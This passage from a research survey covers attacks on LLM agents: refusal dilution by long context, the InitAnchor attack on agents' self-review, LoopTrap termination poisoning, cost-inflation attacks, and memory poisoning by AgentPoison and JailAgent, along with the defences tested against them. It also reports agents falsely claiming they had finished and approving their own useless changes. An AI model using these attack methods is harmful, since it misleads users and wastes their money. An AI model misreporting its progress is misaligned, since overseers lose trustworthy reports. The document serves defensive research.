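Even when reasoning helps an agent recognise harm, the agent may still go ahead. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks where a fact about a person made an ordinary action harmful. When asked for a judgement, agents that reasoned said to stop on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and only 9–15% of matching harmless ones. Agents without reasoning were much worse at telling the two apart. Yet the reasoning agents often confirmed the harmful action, and asking them for a judgement before they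 acted reduced how often they did so by only 11.5 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the risk of calling tools while reasoning by letting open models write simulated tool calls into their reasoning. One model, Phi-4-reasoning, resisted 100% of attacks when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, but about 87% when the limit was 8,000.

### From harmful answers to harmful actions

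Chain-of-Thought Hijacking has so far shown that models will write harmful answers, but not that they will carry out harmful tasks. To test this, researchers would have to give the target models tools and score how much of each harmful task they completed, as AgentHarm does. They would also need matching harmless tasks to check that the agents could still work properly after so much puzzle-solving.

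The attack could be weaker or stronger on agents. An agent has to name the harmful step when it calls a tool, which might restore its refusal signal. But it may also build up thousands of tokens of harmless text during normal work, so an attacker might not need a puzzle at all. An outsider who can only plant text in a web page would also have to get the agent to attempt the puzzle.

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest existing test, which added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm tasks. With random text as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. The abstract gives Grok's final rate as about 10%, while the main text describes it as half the starting rate. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks throughout.

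Fewer refusals did not always lead to more harm. Grok 4 Fast became so unreliable that its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more worrying. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it remained fairly capable, refused slightly less often and completed somewhat more of the harmful tasks. The padding came from the researchers, not the agents' own reasoning, so these results concern long contexts in general and do not directly test refusal dilution. Hadeliya and colleagues also found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had started the task, when it might already have gathered information or used its tools.

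## Why later self-correction rarely undoes a biased first plan

In *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each round of review contributes when an agent checks its own work. The first round did most of the correcting, and a bias that survived it usually lasted until the agent's final decision. They call this weakness initialization anchoring. It matters when hostile text misleads an agent, because the agent's designers may count on a later review to catch what an earlier one missed.

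### Advice based on an interested party's document

The study covers agents that advise a user after reading a document from someone with a stake in the outcome, such as a job applicant, a borrower or a seller. The attacker can alter that document, but not the user's request, the agent's tools or the results those tools return. The attacker tries to create an adversarial direction, which is a bias in the agent's plan towards the attacker's preferred outcome. An attack succeeds if this bias persists in the final decision.

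In one illustration, a user asks whether a financial product is worth buying. In the product description, the seller advertises an annual return of up to 12% and stresses strong recent performance. The agent's first plan focuses on these points and tentatively recommends buying. The agent then learns from market information that the price is volatile and the product is hard to sell quickly. A review step finds that the plan overlooked the difficulty of selling, and the revised plan calls the product unsuitable. Review works as intended here, but Zang and colleagues wanted to know how often and in which round this happens.

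Zang and colleagues compared four agent designs, all running on GPT-5.1. Two of them, ReAct and Reflexion, appeared earlier in this report. In the third, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model drafts an answer, writes feedback on the draft and then revises it. In the fourth, *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model checks its draft with outside tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, before revising. Zang and colleagues adapted each method to an agent that plans, calls a tool and plans again.

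| Design | What the agent can use to revise its plan |
|---|---|
| ReAct | Results from its tools |
| Self-Refine | Tool results and a critique by the same model |
| Reflexion | Tool results and a written reflection on the record so far |
| CRITIC | Tool results and information retrieved from independent sources |

The agents worked on 112 tasks in 16 domains, including finance, healthcare and online shopping. In every task, an agent with a biased plan could use its tools to find enough evidence to reject the attacker's preferred outcome. In one task, the agent had to decide whether a bank should directly approve a loan to a freelancer with a debt ratio of 55%. It could look up the policy, which ruled this out for ratios above 50%, and run a separate affordability check, which also returned a recommendation against direct approval.

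### What happens to 100 biased plans

Zang and colleagues first used three existing attacks: a plain injected command, the foot-in-the-door attack, and a stealthier method that rewrites text according to rules. For each round t they calculated a correction rate

ρₜ = Mₜ / Nₜ

where Nₜ is the number of adversarial directions still active at the start of the round and Mₜ the number that the round corrected. Across the attacks and designs, the rate was 46% in round one, 12.81% in round two and 7.08% in round three. Each rate applies only to the directions left over from the round before, so 100 biased plans would fare as follows.

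| Round | Biased at the start | Corrected | Still biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 6.9 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 47.1 | 3.3 | 43.7 |

About 44 survive all three rounds. The final attack success rate was 43.5%, so very little correction seems to have happened after round three. The final rate alone shows that more than half of the attacks failed, but not that about four-fifths of the corrections happened in round one. A designer who saw only that rate might add more rounds of review and gain almost nothing.

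### Do later rounds only get the harder cases?

Later self-correction may fail simply because the first round removes the easy cases, leaving plans that any reviewer would find hard to correct. Zang and colleagues tested this by interfering with one round at a time and letting the others run normally.

Suppressing correction in a single round, by forcing the adversarial direction to stay in the revised plan, raised final attack success by 29.9 percentage points for round one, 9.0 for round two and 3.8 for round three. The round-one figure is the most informative because it shows how often later rounds correct plans that round one would have corrected. Round one normally corrects about 46 plans in 100. With that correction suppressed, about 30 of those 46 ended as successful attacks, so later rounds corrected only about a third of them. Later rounds normally correct about a fifth of the plans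 that survive round one. The plans that reach later rounds are therefore somewhat harder to correct, but this explains only part of the drop in correction after round one.

The estimate is rough because forcing a biased plan on the agent also adds text favouring the attacker to the agent's record. Suppressing corrections in round two raised the attack's success rate by 9.0 points, although that round normally corrects only about 7 plans in 100. The intervention apparently did more than cancel corrections, so the figure for round one may also be too high.

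In the reverse test, the researchers replaced a biased plan with a corrected one. Doing this in round one lowered final attack success by 13.7 points, and doing it in later rounds lowered it by less. Even after the round-one correction, roughly 30% of attacks still succeeded. The seller's text was still in the context and could presumably bias the plan again, so the first plan cannot be the only thing that sustains the bias.

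A third experiment varied when the hostile content arrived but kept the number of later reviews the same. The attack success rate was 43.5% when the content arrived before planning, 38.7% after round one, 34.4% after round two and 29.9% after round three. Timing should have made no difference if the first review after the content arrived were always the strongest. Zang and colleagues conclude that hostile content is most effective when it can shape the initial plan. However, an agent in its fourth round has usually both formed a plan and gathered facts, and the experiment cannot show which protected it.

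### What keeps a biased plan alive

The agent's own history is one cause. Self-Refine keeps this history on purpose. If x is the request, yₜ the draft in round t and fₜ the feedback on it, the model M writes its next draft from everything so far:

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Madaan and colleagues kept the earlier drafts so that the model could learn from its mistakes. But if the feedback misses a bias in the first draft, the model rereads the biased draft in every later round. Zang and colleagues found that attack success fell from 43.5% to 30.7% when agents saw only the most recent round, and to 27.2% when agents saw the full history with neutral wording in place of the earlier plans and feedback that favoured the attacker. The neutral version was about as long as the original, so the length of the history cannot explain the fall to 27.2%.

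The first plan also has an effect of its own. In another experiment, the researchers wrote four versions of the plan and kept the hostile document, the first tool result and the review method the same.

| First plan | Corrected in round one (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed to the attacker's outcome | 89.5 | 6.0 |
| Neutral | 69.0 | 17.3 |
| Mildly in favour | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| Strongly in favour | 52.0 | 37.4 |

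With the same document, the attack succeeded more than twice as often after a mildly biased plan as after a neutral one. Only the plan changed, so this is the study's clearest evidence for anchoring. A strongly biased plan helped the attacker less than a mild one. It largely ignored the proper criteria for the decision and visibly conflicted with the task, whereas the mild plan still listed those criteria and so looked reasonable on review.

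Missing evidence had the largest effect. When the tools returned nothing against the attacker's outcome, 58.8% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 43.5% when agents searched as usual, and it fell to 18.3% when the researchers gave them all the available counterevidence. Much of the apparent failure to self-correct was thus a failure to find facts that a tool could have supplied. An agent that already leans towards buying may not look up reasons against it, in which case the first plan would also limit the evidence available to later reviews.

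### Self-review when nobody is attacking

Research on ordinary mistakes helps explain these results. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to correct its answer without outside feedback. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the known answers to stop it from revising correct ones, its score rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could fix some errors, but it could not reliably tell which answers were wrong.

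Madaan and colleagues had reported large gains from self-review, but mainly on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's dialogue replies 74.6% of the time with Self-Refine and 25.4% without it. On mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was that everything looked good. Gains also shrank from round to round, even without an attacker. When the task was to write a sentence containing many given concepts, the average score rose by 11.3 points in the first revision, 6.4 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some of the decline that Zang and colleagues measured may therefore be a general feature of repeated review.

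Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the early work in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no study in which a model reliably improved its answers by prompting itself for feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. Reliable outside feedback and large-scale training in correction did help. A later survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), also reports mixed and often negative results for intrinsic self-correction, while outside or stronger feedback improved results in every comparison it lists.

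Reasoning models review their answers without being asked, but they seldom change them. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight such models on mathematics. Over 90% of the reflections that followed a first answer confirmed it, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Many of the confirmed answers were already correct, so the high confirmation rate alone does not show that reflection is failing. But reflection raised final accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, while using 17% to 48% of the models' tokens.

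One reason may be that models treat their own text more leniently than other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and defined the blind spot as

1 − P(correct | own error) / P(correct | user's error)

Language models correct fewer errors in their own replies than in a user's message. Tsui calls the percentage drop a blind spot, so a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Tsui traced this to training conversations that rarely show speakers correcting themselves, and additional training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. An agent may likewise fail to correct a biased plan written in its own words.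 However, the errors in this test were planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them, so many natural errors may be too hard for the model that made them to detect.

There is similar evidence on matters of judgement, which are closer to the tasks in Zang and colleagues' study. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, started from a rule about rational belief. If b is the probability someone now gives to a claim and Δb the later change in it, then

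E[Δb | b = p] = 0

for every p. Someone who could predict the direction of their own change of mind should already have made the change. The researchers measured how far a model's starting belief predicted its later shift. A score of 0.1 means that a starting belief 10 points higher goes with a shift one point further upwards. In 51 of 54 set-ups with a chain of thought, the score was positive, so the models tended to move further towards their first view. The average was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for decisions on whether to accept a scientific paper and 0.10 for questions of value. These are small shifts for a single step of reasoning, but they can add up over a long chain.

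Studies tend to select their cases by outcome, which makes it hard to tell how often agents recover in practice. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs in which nobody had attacked the agents. The fault typically entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample excluded runs in which an agent caught its mistake and succeeded.

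*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), by contrast, provides data from runs that succeeded. In 119 successful AI runs of a puzzle game with unexplained rules, the models later corrected 451 of 593 wrong conclusions about how the game worked, or 76%. The game also showed a result after every move, which could expose a wrong conclusion. An agent gets no such check on a biased recommendation unless it looks for one.

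### An attack aimed at the first review

Zang and colleagues then built InitAnchor, an attack whose text is meant to survive the first round of review. They tested it on the four designs and on versions of Self-Refine and Reflexion with an added warning about misleading claims in outside material. The agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash.

The attacks succeeded 76.1% of the time on average when the attacker could practise on the target with a limited number of queries and see summaries of its plans, and 72.0% when the attacker had no access to the target and practised on a substitute. In round one, the agents corrected only 21% and 25% of the adversarial directions, respectively, compared with 46% for the older attacks. With an honest document, the agents reached the attacker's preferred outcome 9% of the time, so most of these successes were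 due to the attack. On GPT-5.1, the best of the older attacks succeeded 54% of the time.

The agents averaged 5.1 rounds of planning under the stronger attack, compared with 3.9 without an attack, so a lack of review does not explain their failures. The warnings lowered the attack success rate only slightly, from about 78% to 74%, when the attacker had access to the target, and made no clear difference when the attacker did not.

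The results for CRITIC are harder to reconcile with the research on ordinary mistakes. Gou and colleagues found that looking things up made self-correction work. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 62.0% with a search engine, but only to 55.2% when the model had to supply its own evidence. Yet InitAnchor succeeded slightly more often against CRITIC agents than against plain ReAct agents (78% versus 75% with access to the target). Outside information may help less when a question requires weighing several considerations than when a search can reveal the answer. It also helps only if the retrieved facts bear on the bias, and complete counterevidence did sharply reduce the older attacks' success.

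The attack also succeeded 69% of the time on average, without access to the target, in a test on six widely used agent platforms and software frameworks, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain. The researchers set up these agents themselves, with their own tools and the same planning procedure, so the test shows that the weakness carries over to popular software but does not measure the risk in any deployed product. A panel of AI judges scored the main experiments and agreed with the majority of five human annotators in 89% to 96% of cases, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the high success rates. None of the five models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, which may resist the attack better.

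### Six existing defences and a shorter history

InitAnchor remained the most successful attack under each of six existing defences, with success rates between 49% and 82%. Two of the defences filter the input. One flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other, Llama Guard, classifies content as harmful or safe. These filters did little because the attack's text reads naturally and contains no commands. Two other defences change the input. SmoothLLM alters it at random, and a purifier built on GPT-5 rewrites suspicious material in neutral terms. These lowered the success rate to between 51% and 63%. A rewrite that keeps a document useful may also keep the claims that bias the plan.

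The last two defences operate on the agent as a whole. MELON looks for inconsistencies in the agent's behaviour, while CaMeL restricts how far untrusted content can influence its plans and tool calls. CaMeL was the strongest of the six defences, but InitAnchor still succeeded against it 53% of the time with access to the target and 49% without. An agent has to read a product description to judge the product, so even a system that stops the description from triggering a payment must still let the agent use it as evidence for a recommendation.

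Zang and colleagues' own defence has a second model rewrite the agent's history after every round. The new version keeps the completed steps, the tool calls and the evidence they returned, but leaves out the agent's earlier reasoning and recommendations. On Reflexion, this reduced InitAnchor's success rate from 82% to 35% with access to the target and from 73% to 28% without. The results on ReAct were similar. Correction in round one rose from 16% to 46%, and from 24% to 58%.

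These results fit the earlier finding that neutral wording in the history weakens an attack, and they support the view that agents rely on their own past endorsements. Zang and colleagues call the results preliminary. They tested the defence only on GPT-5.1, did not redesign the attack to evade it, and reported no effect on the quality of ordinary work, where an agent may need its earlier reasoning. The 35% success rate is still far above the 9% that an honest document produces.

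*DeepRewind* (2026) is more selective. It records which of a research agent's claims and plans depend on each early commitment, and rolls back only those when evidence overturns the commitment. Such a system has to recognise when a commitment is wrong, which is harder than recognising that the agent has made one. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta, 2026) compared a model's hidden states at the same step of repeated runs. Their similarity showed when the agent's behaviour had settled, but not whether it had settled on the right answer.

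### Biased advice and unauthorised actions

The harm in this study differs from the thefts in earlier sections, where the agent does something its user never authorised, such as an email assistant sending the user's files to a stranger. Here the agent reads what its user gave it, calls permitted tools and returns the recommendation it was asked for. Only its judgement is wrong, as in the case of the scientific paper containing praise of itself.

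Wang and colleagues draw this distinction formally. A task has a goal G and a set A of actions that the agent may take. The agent completes the task if G holds at the end, but it complies with policy only if

aₜ ∈ A for every step t

where aₜ is the action at step t. A biased plan can do its damage only through the final answer, so a correction at any point before that answer is enough. An unauthorised action breaks the second condition as soon as it happens, and no later correction can change that.

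In one of their cases, which involved no attacker, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Correcting the agent's plan at that point would have helped it find the right colleague, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

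The correction rates therefore mean less for an agent that acts as it goes. Round one corrects 46% of biased plans, but even those are safe only if the agent has not already done something harmful during that round. Zang and colleagues did not test such actions. Rules against unauthorised actions are easier to write than rules against bad advice. But if a bank lets its agent approve loans directly, a biased judgement would become a real loan without breaking any access rule, because the approval would be within the agent's permissions.

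Cleaning up an agent's history after it has acted can do harm. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had just entered a wrong value in a planning task and had other models take over. The new models got 66% of the next entries right when given a truthful note about the error, compared with 51% when given an empty note of the same length. When the researchers rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in place and the record no longer showed it. Zang and colleagues' defence keeps tool calls and their results, which should preserve the evidence of a mistaken action. A summary that left them out, or recorded a failed step as a success, could remove the agent's best chance of finding the damage.

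## Attacks on an agent's judgement that its task is complete

Agents judge whether their task is complete as they work, and an attacker can target that judgement. If the agent wrongly decides that it hasn't finished, it keeps working. Each extra step uses computing time and costs money, and if the steps include sending messages or changing records, the agent may repeat those actions too.

Most agents have no fixed stopping point. After each step, the agent compares what it has done with the goal, usually in its own words, and continues if something seems missing. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of making this decision. Some agents prompt their own model to judge whether the task is complete, while others stop when the model writes a final answer or makes no further tool call. An outside check, such as a software test or a person's approval, is more robust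 but works only where somebody can verify the result. Most production systems therefore leave the decision to the model.

The model decides whether its task is complete based on its context, which may include text written by strangers. For example, an email assistant that has already found a supplier's delivery date might keep checking it because the supplier's message implies that the date still needs checking.

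### Text that makes finished work look unfinished

Xu and colleagues call this attack termination poisoning. It is a form of indirect prompt injection meant only to prolong the agent's work. They measured its effect by dividing the number of steps the agent took under attack by the number it took without the attack, and counted an attack as successful if the steps at least doubled.

The study, published in May 2026, tested eight agents that used the same ReAct design but different models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 60 tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools such as web search. The tools were simulated so that dead links and changing websites could not affect the number of steps.

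Texts based on fixed templates increased the number of steps 2.33-fold on average. LoopTrap, an automated system that adapts the text to the agent and the task, increased steps 3.57-fold and tokens 3.93-fold. The averages for individual agents ranged from 2.49-fold on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.31-fold on Gemini 3 Pro. Xu and colleagues also report a peak of 25-fold in their abstract, but don't identify the agent or task.

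For one question, GPT-4o normally needed six steps to work out which two countries in a group of South-East Asian states had the capitals furthest apart. A generic planted text added only one step, but a text adapted to the question led the agent to take 24 steps. It spent most of them searching one website after another for a table of distances, and then gave the same answer.

LoopTrap's overall attack success rate was 86.3%, but this counts a pairing of agent and task as a success if any text worked in up to 20 rounds of up to three attempts each. After each failure, the system also used the agent's record to improve the next text. An attacker would therefore need a similar agent to practise on, even though the finished text works without access to the victim's agent.

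The agents differed in what swayed them. On one task, Kimi K2 Thinking abandoned a nearly correct line of reasoning when the planted text was presented as authoritative, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the same text. Grok 4 went through long rounds of rechecking that Kimi avoided. Xu and colleagues attribute this to stable habits in each model, such as deferring to apparent authority or continuing to verify its own work. Verifying work is useful in ordinary tasks, so developers can't simply train models to stop doing it.

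The evidence that these habits are stable is mixed. Tailoring the attack to a model's measured habits raised the average success rate only from about 82% to 86%, and the rate fell on GLM-5. The paper also gives two different accounts of GPT-4o's main weakness.

The effect also varied by type of task. One kind of planted text multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics. An agent can more easily check that it has finished a mathematics problem than an open-ended question, which has no clear end point.

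### Why extra steps can be expensive

A model usually rereads the whole context at every call, so the cost can grow faster than the number of steps. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over N calls as

N × P + (N(N − 1) / 2) × R

where P is the length of the initial prompt and R the length of each tool result. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and results of 1,000 tokens, six calls use 27,000 input tokens and 24 calls use 324,000. Four times as many steps thus use 12 times as many tokens. The formula assumes that the agent keeps every result in full. In the LoopTrap tests, tokens rose only slightly faster than steps, so the effect seems to have been small there.

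Zhang and colleagues tested attacks in which a tool returned inflated results and encouraged further calls. Of the 69 attack sessions they could price, 51 cost more than $0.10 and the most expensive cost $3.40. No ordinary session cost more than $0.025. Such attacks can be hard to notice. In a related attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), the agent still completed its task correctly, and monitors of its output and actions rarely flagged anything.

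### Misjudged progress without an attacker

Agents misjudge their progress even when nobody is attacking them. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents in a simulated telecoms support service label each reply with the stage the task had reached, and compared the labels with the system's actual state. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right 87% to 89% of the time after the task was complete, but only 6% to 12% of the time midway through.

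Three newer models had the opposite weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were right 74% to 100% of the time midway through a task, but only 48% to 64% of the time at completion. Every wrong label at completion named an earlier stage, which is the error LoopTrap is designed to cause. (The figures for GPT-6 Astra disregard a formatting error that made all its labels invalid.) However, a wrong label does not always lead to more work, and some tasks ended with a transfer to a human, so it could be reasonable to treat them as unresolved.

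Circumstances unrelated to progress also changed the agents' reports. When Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6% to 64% across nine models.

A July 2026 study by Park and Choi shows how an agent's loop can continue without making further progress. The agent edited a website's sign-up pages over six cycles, and sign-ups were counted using simulated users. The agent called every change an improvement, and in one run its own verdict decided which changes to keep. Sign-ups in that run rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles, then fell to 91 over the next three as the agent added customer praise and other plausible touches.

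Final sign-ups averaged 77 when the agent judged its own work, 87 when a stronger model judged it, and 113 when an outside evaluator measured the sign-ups. The stronger model accepted some harmful changes and rejected 38% of the real improvements. Each average comes from three runs with one agent, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that the agent and the stronger model both made mistakes.

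Park and Choi began the work after observing a real web service whose agent had run for 61 cycles over six weeks. The agent's own review accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but its review rewarded new analysis, and this observation could itself count as that.

Endless loops can also come from the software around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a program that searches an agent's source code for cycles of model or tool calls that have no effective limit. The program flagged 74 cases in 6,549 public projects. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects (fewer than 1%), and found seven others that the program had missed. The confirmed cases are loops that the code permits, not recorded incidents.

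In one case, an NVIDIA virtual assistant handled each empty reply from the model by adding a corrective message to the context and asking again, with no limit on tries. A limit elsewhere in a program may not help. For example, a cap on a helper's turns does not stop the main agent from calling the helper again. In 26 of the 68 cases, leaving the loop depended on the model's own output. Text like LoopTrap's could do the most damage in those cases, because no fixed limit would end the loop.

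### Limits on steps and spending

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends stopping an agent's loop when any of several independent conditions is met: the goal is verified as achieved, the agent reaches a cap on steps (typically 20 to 50), it uses up its budget, a test detects a lack of progress, or a fatal error occurs. Ordinary software counts the steps and the spending, so the cap and the budget work even when the model judges that its task is unfinished.

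A hard limit on steps does not change that belief. In the question about capitals, the agent would never have reached a cap of 50 steps. With a cap of 20, the user would have paid for 20 steps and received no answer to a question that normally takes six. Restarting the agent would expose it to the same text again. If the steps had included sending messages, the agent would have sent them before it reached the limit.

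Tests for lack of progress are meant to be more selective. One such test stops an agent if its last three outputs are identical, but it would not stop an agent that searches a different website at each step. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) combines several signals, starting with those that need the least computation, but still adds an unconditional limit to guarantee that the loop ends.

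Fixed limits disrupt long, legitimate tasks the most. Zhang and colleagues applied a cap of five consecutive rounds of tool use to 60 workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and it interrupted all of them. When they applied the cap only if the context was growing abnormally, it interrupted none of the workflows, and the full set of controls still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. In 40 of those attacks, however, the first control to respond was one that detects sudden growth in the context, and a short, persuasive passage might not trigger it.

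A fixed budget of $0.10 caused similar problems. Agents completed 13 of 24 workflows and ran out of money on nine others after reaching nine of the ten milestones. They completed 22 when the software could raise the budget to as much as $0.16 as it verified their progress. The researchers did not test a fixed budget of $0.16, so the larger budget may account for much of this gain.

Few tool providers build in such limits. Zhang and colleagues examined the full code of 95 public projects that connect agents to tools. They found a relevant safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost.

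Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, gave each subtask its own token budget and had trusted software, rather than the agent, check that the subtask was complete. On ordinary tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, agents succeeded 76% of the time with or without these controls. At the highest attack intensities, the controls cut token use by 77% when tools returned oversized results, but by only 5% when false errors made the agent retry. The false errors had increased token use by about a fifth, so there was less to save.

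The controls also reduced the task success rate from 57% to 43% in the heaviest attack that filled the context with unwanted text. Recovery after an interruption had an even larger effect. Chen and colleagues set aside a limited reserve of tokens so that an interrupted agent could resume from its last verified state. With this reserve, agents completed 55% to 64% of tasks across the three kinds of attack, compared with 21% to 31% without it.

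### Independent tests of completion

An outside test can replace the agent's judgement where a program can recognise a finished task. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, let an agent finish only if it linked every required claim in its answer to a recorded tool result and a program could reproduce the answer from those results. In 66 runs that began with an unfinished task, the agent never stopped with an unsupported answer under this test, compared with 40 times under an ordinary controller. The test did not delay any of the 66 tasks that were already finished. On average, it added 0.9 turns and about 4,650 tokens per run, at a cost of roughly a quarter of a cent.

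A language model that reviewed the full record was less reliable. It allowed 18 unsupported stops and failed to accept 21 of the 66 finished tasks as complete. Adding a second model as a reviewer can therefore cause needless work even without an attacker.

Liu's test mainly prevents an agent from stopping too soon. It runs when the agent proposes to finish, which an agent attacked with LoopTrap may not do. To counter LoopTrap, software would have to run the test after every step and end the task as soon as the test passed. Xu and colleagues suggest a related defence, in which an isolated module checks progress against objective criteria before the agent may continue, but they did not evaluate it.

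The test also requires someone to specify in advance what a complete answer contains. That is practical for the lookups, totals and rankings in Liu's experiment, but much harder for open-ended questions, where agents were most vulnerable to LoopTrap. The test confirms only that the recorded results support the answer, so it would accept an answer based on a false result.

For open-ended goals, Park and Choi recommend a separate evaluator that measures real outcomes. It doesn't need to give the agent detailed feedback: the final average was 110 when it returned only a verdict, without the sign-up figures, and 113 with full feedback. But developers have to design the evaluator for each service and keep it running. On a long task, it may also reject useful maintenance that changes no measured outcome, or block a plan that has to make things worse before improving them.

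The evaluator's measure can also be wrong. In one cycle, the agent removed email verification from the sign-up process, and sign-ups rose by seven. An evaluator that counted sign-ups would have accepted the change, but the model that judged from the text alone rejected it for merely inflating the number of unverified users.

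## Poisoned memory that redirects later reasoning

The attacks described so far take effect during the task in which the agent reads the hostile text. An agent with long-term memory can carry that text into later tasks. It may read a false statement in an email, save a note of it, and act on the note weeks later, when the email is no longer in its context. The user's later request is ordinary, and nothing else the agent reads for that task needs to contain an attack.

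### How a false record reaches a later decision

Some agents save whole cases, each containing a request and the reasoning or code that answered it. Others save short facts, the user's preferences, or, like Reflexion, reflections on past attempts. A large memory does not fit in the context, so the agent needs a way to find the few records relevant to its current task.

The usual method relies on a small model called an embedder. It turns each record into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the new request, and the software then retrieves the records whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

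sim(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

where q is the vector of the request and k that of a record. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and a request to pay a supplier had the vector (0.8, 0.6). A note about the supplier's bank account at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96, and a note about a lunch order at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0. The software would add the first note to the context, and the agent would reason from it.

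This score reflects what a record is about, not whether it is true. Suppose a user tells an email assistant which account a supplier uses, and the assistant saves a note of it. Later, a stranger emails to say the account has changed, and the assistant saves a note of that too. When the user asks it to pay the month's invoice, it retrieves both notes, reasons that the newer one must be a correction, and pays the stranger. That reasoning would have been sensible if the newer note had been true.

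### AgentPoison and its trigger

Early research assumed the attacker had direct access to the agent's memory. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted a few false cases in the memories of agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records. They used a gradient-guided search to find a trigger, a short phrase that moves a request's vector into a region occupied only by the planted cases. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point on average.

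The paper's abstract reports an average success rate above 80%, but that figure matches how often the agents retrieved only planted cases (81%). The intended harm followed in 63% of tests. The trigger also had to appear in the user's request, which an outsider can't normally arrange.

### JailAgent

JailAgent, published at the ACL 2026 conference, leaves the request unchanged. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Fixating on Prompts*, describe three stages:

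- Trigger Extraction finds the words already in the request that most affect a stand-in model's answer.
- Reasoning Hijacking trains a small ranking component to prefer poisoned answers, and uses it to choose among several candidates.
- Constraint Tightening adjusts how the system represents the chosen words, so that they match planted records better than ordinary ones.

The method therefore optimises two things, the retrieval of planted records and the ranking of candidate answers.

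Mao and colleagues tested three agents on eight datasets. VideoAgent answers questions about videos, ReAct-UALA answers general knowledge questions, and EHRAgent queries health records. ReAct-UALA ran on seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the other two agents ran on six of them. They compared their attack with AgentPoison; BadChain, which plants malicious reasoning steps in worked examples; and PAIR, which rewrites the request automatically. At least five people reviewed the log of each run. The table shows the reviewers' verdicts for GPT-5.

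| Agent and dataset | Planted records retrieved, JailAgent (%) | Attack success, JailAgent (%) | Attack success, AgentPoison (%) | Task score, no attack (%) | Task score, JailAgent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct-UALA, StrategyQA | 72 | 66 | 54 | 81 | 80 |
| ReAct-UALA, MMLU | 70 | 66 | 55 | 72 | 72 |
| ReAct-UALA, HotpotQA | 36 | 33 | 30 | 41 | 42 |
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 66 | 57 | 54 | 57 | 56 |
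| EHRAgent, eICU | 91 | 89 | 77 | 46 | 45 |
| EHRAgent, TREQS | 68 | 62 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| VideoAgent, EgoSchema | 53 | 46 | 36 | 56 | 54 |
| VideoAgent, NExT-QA | 62 | 56 | 53 | 69 | 69 |

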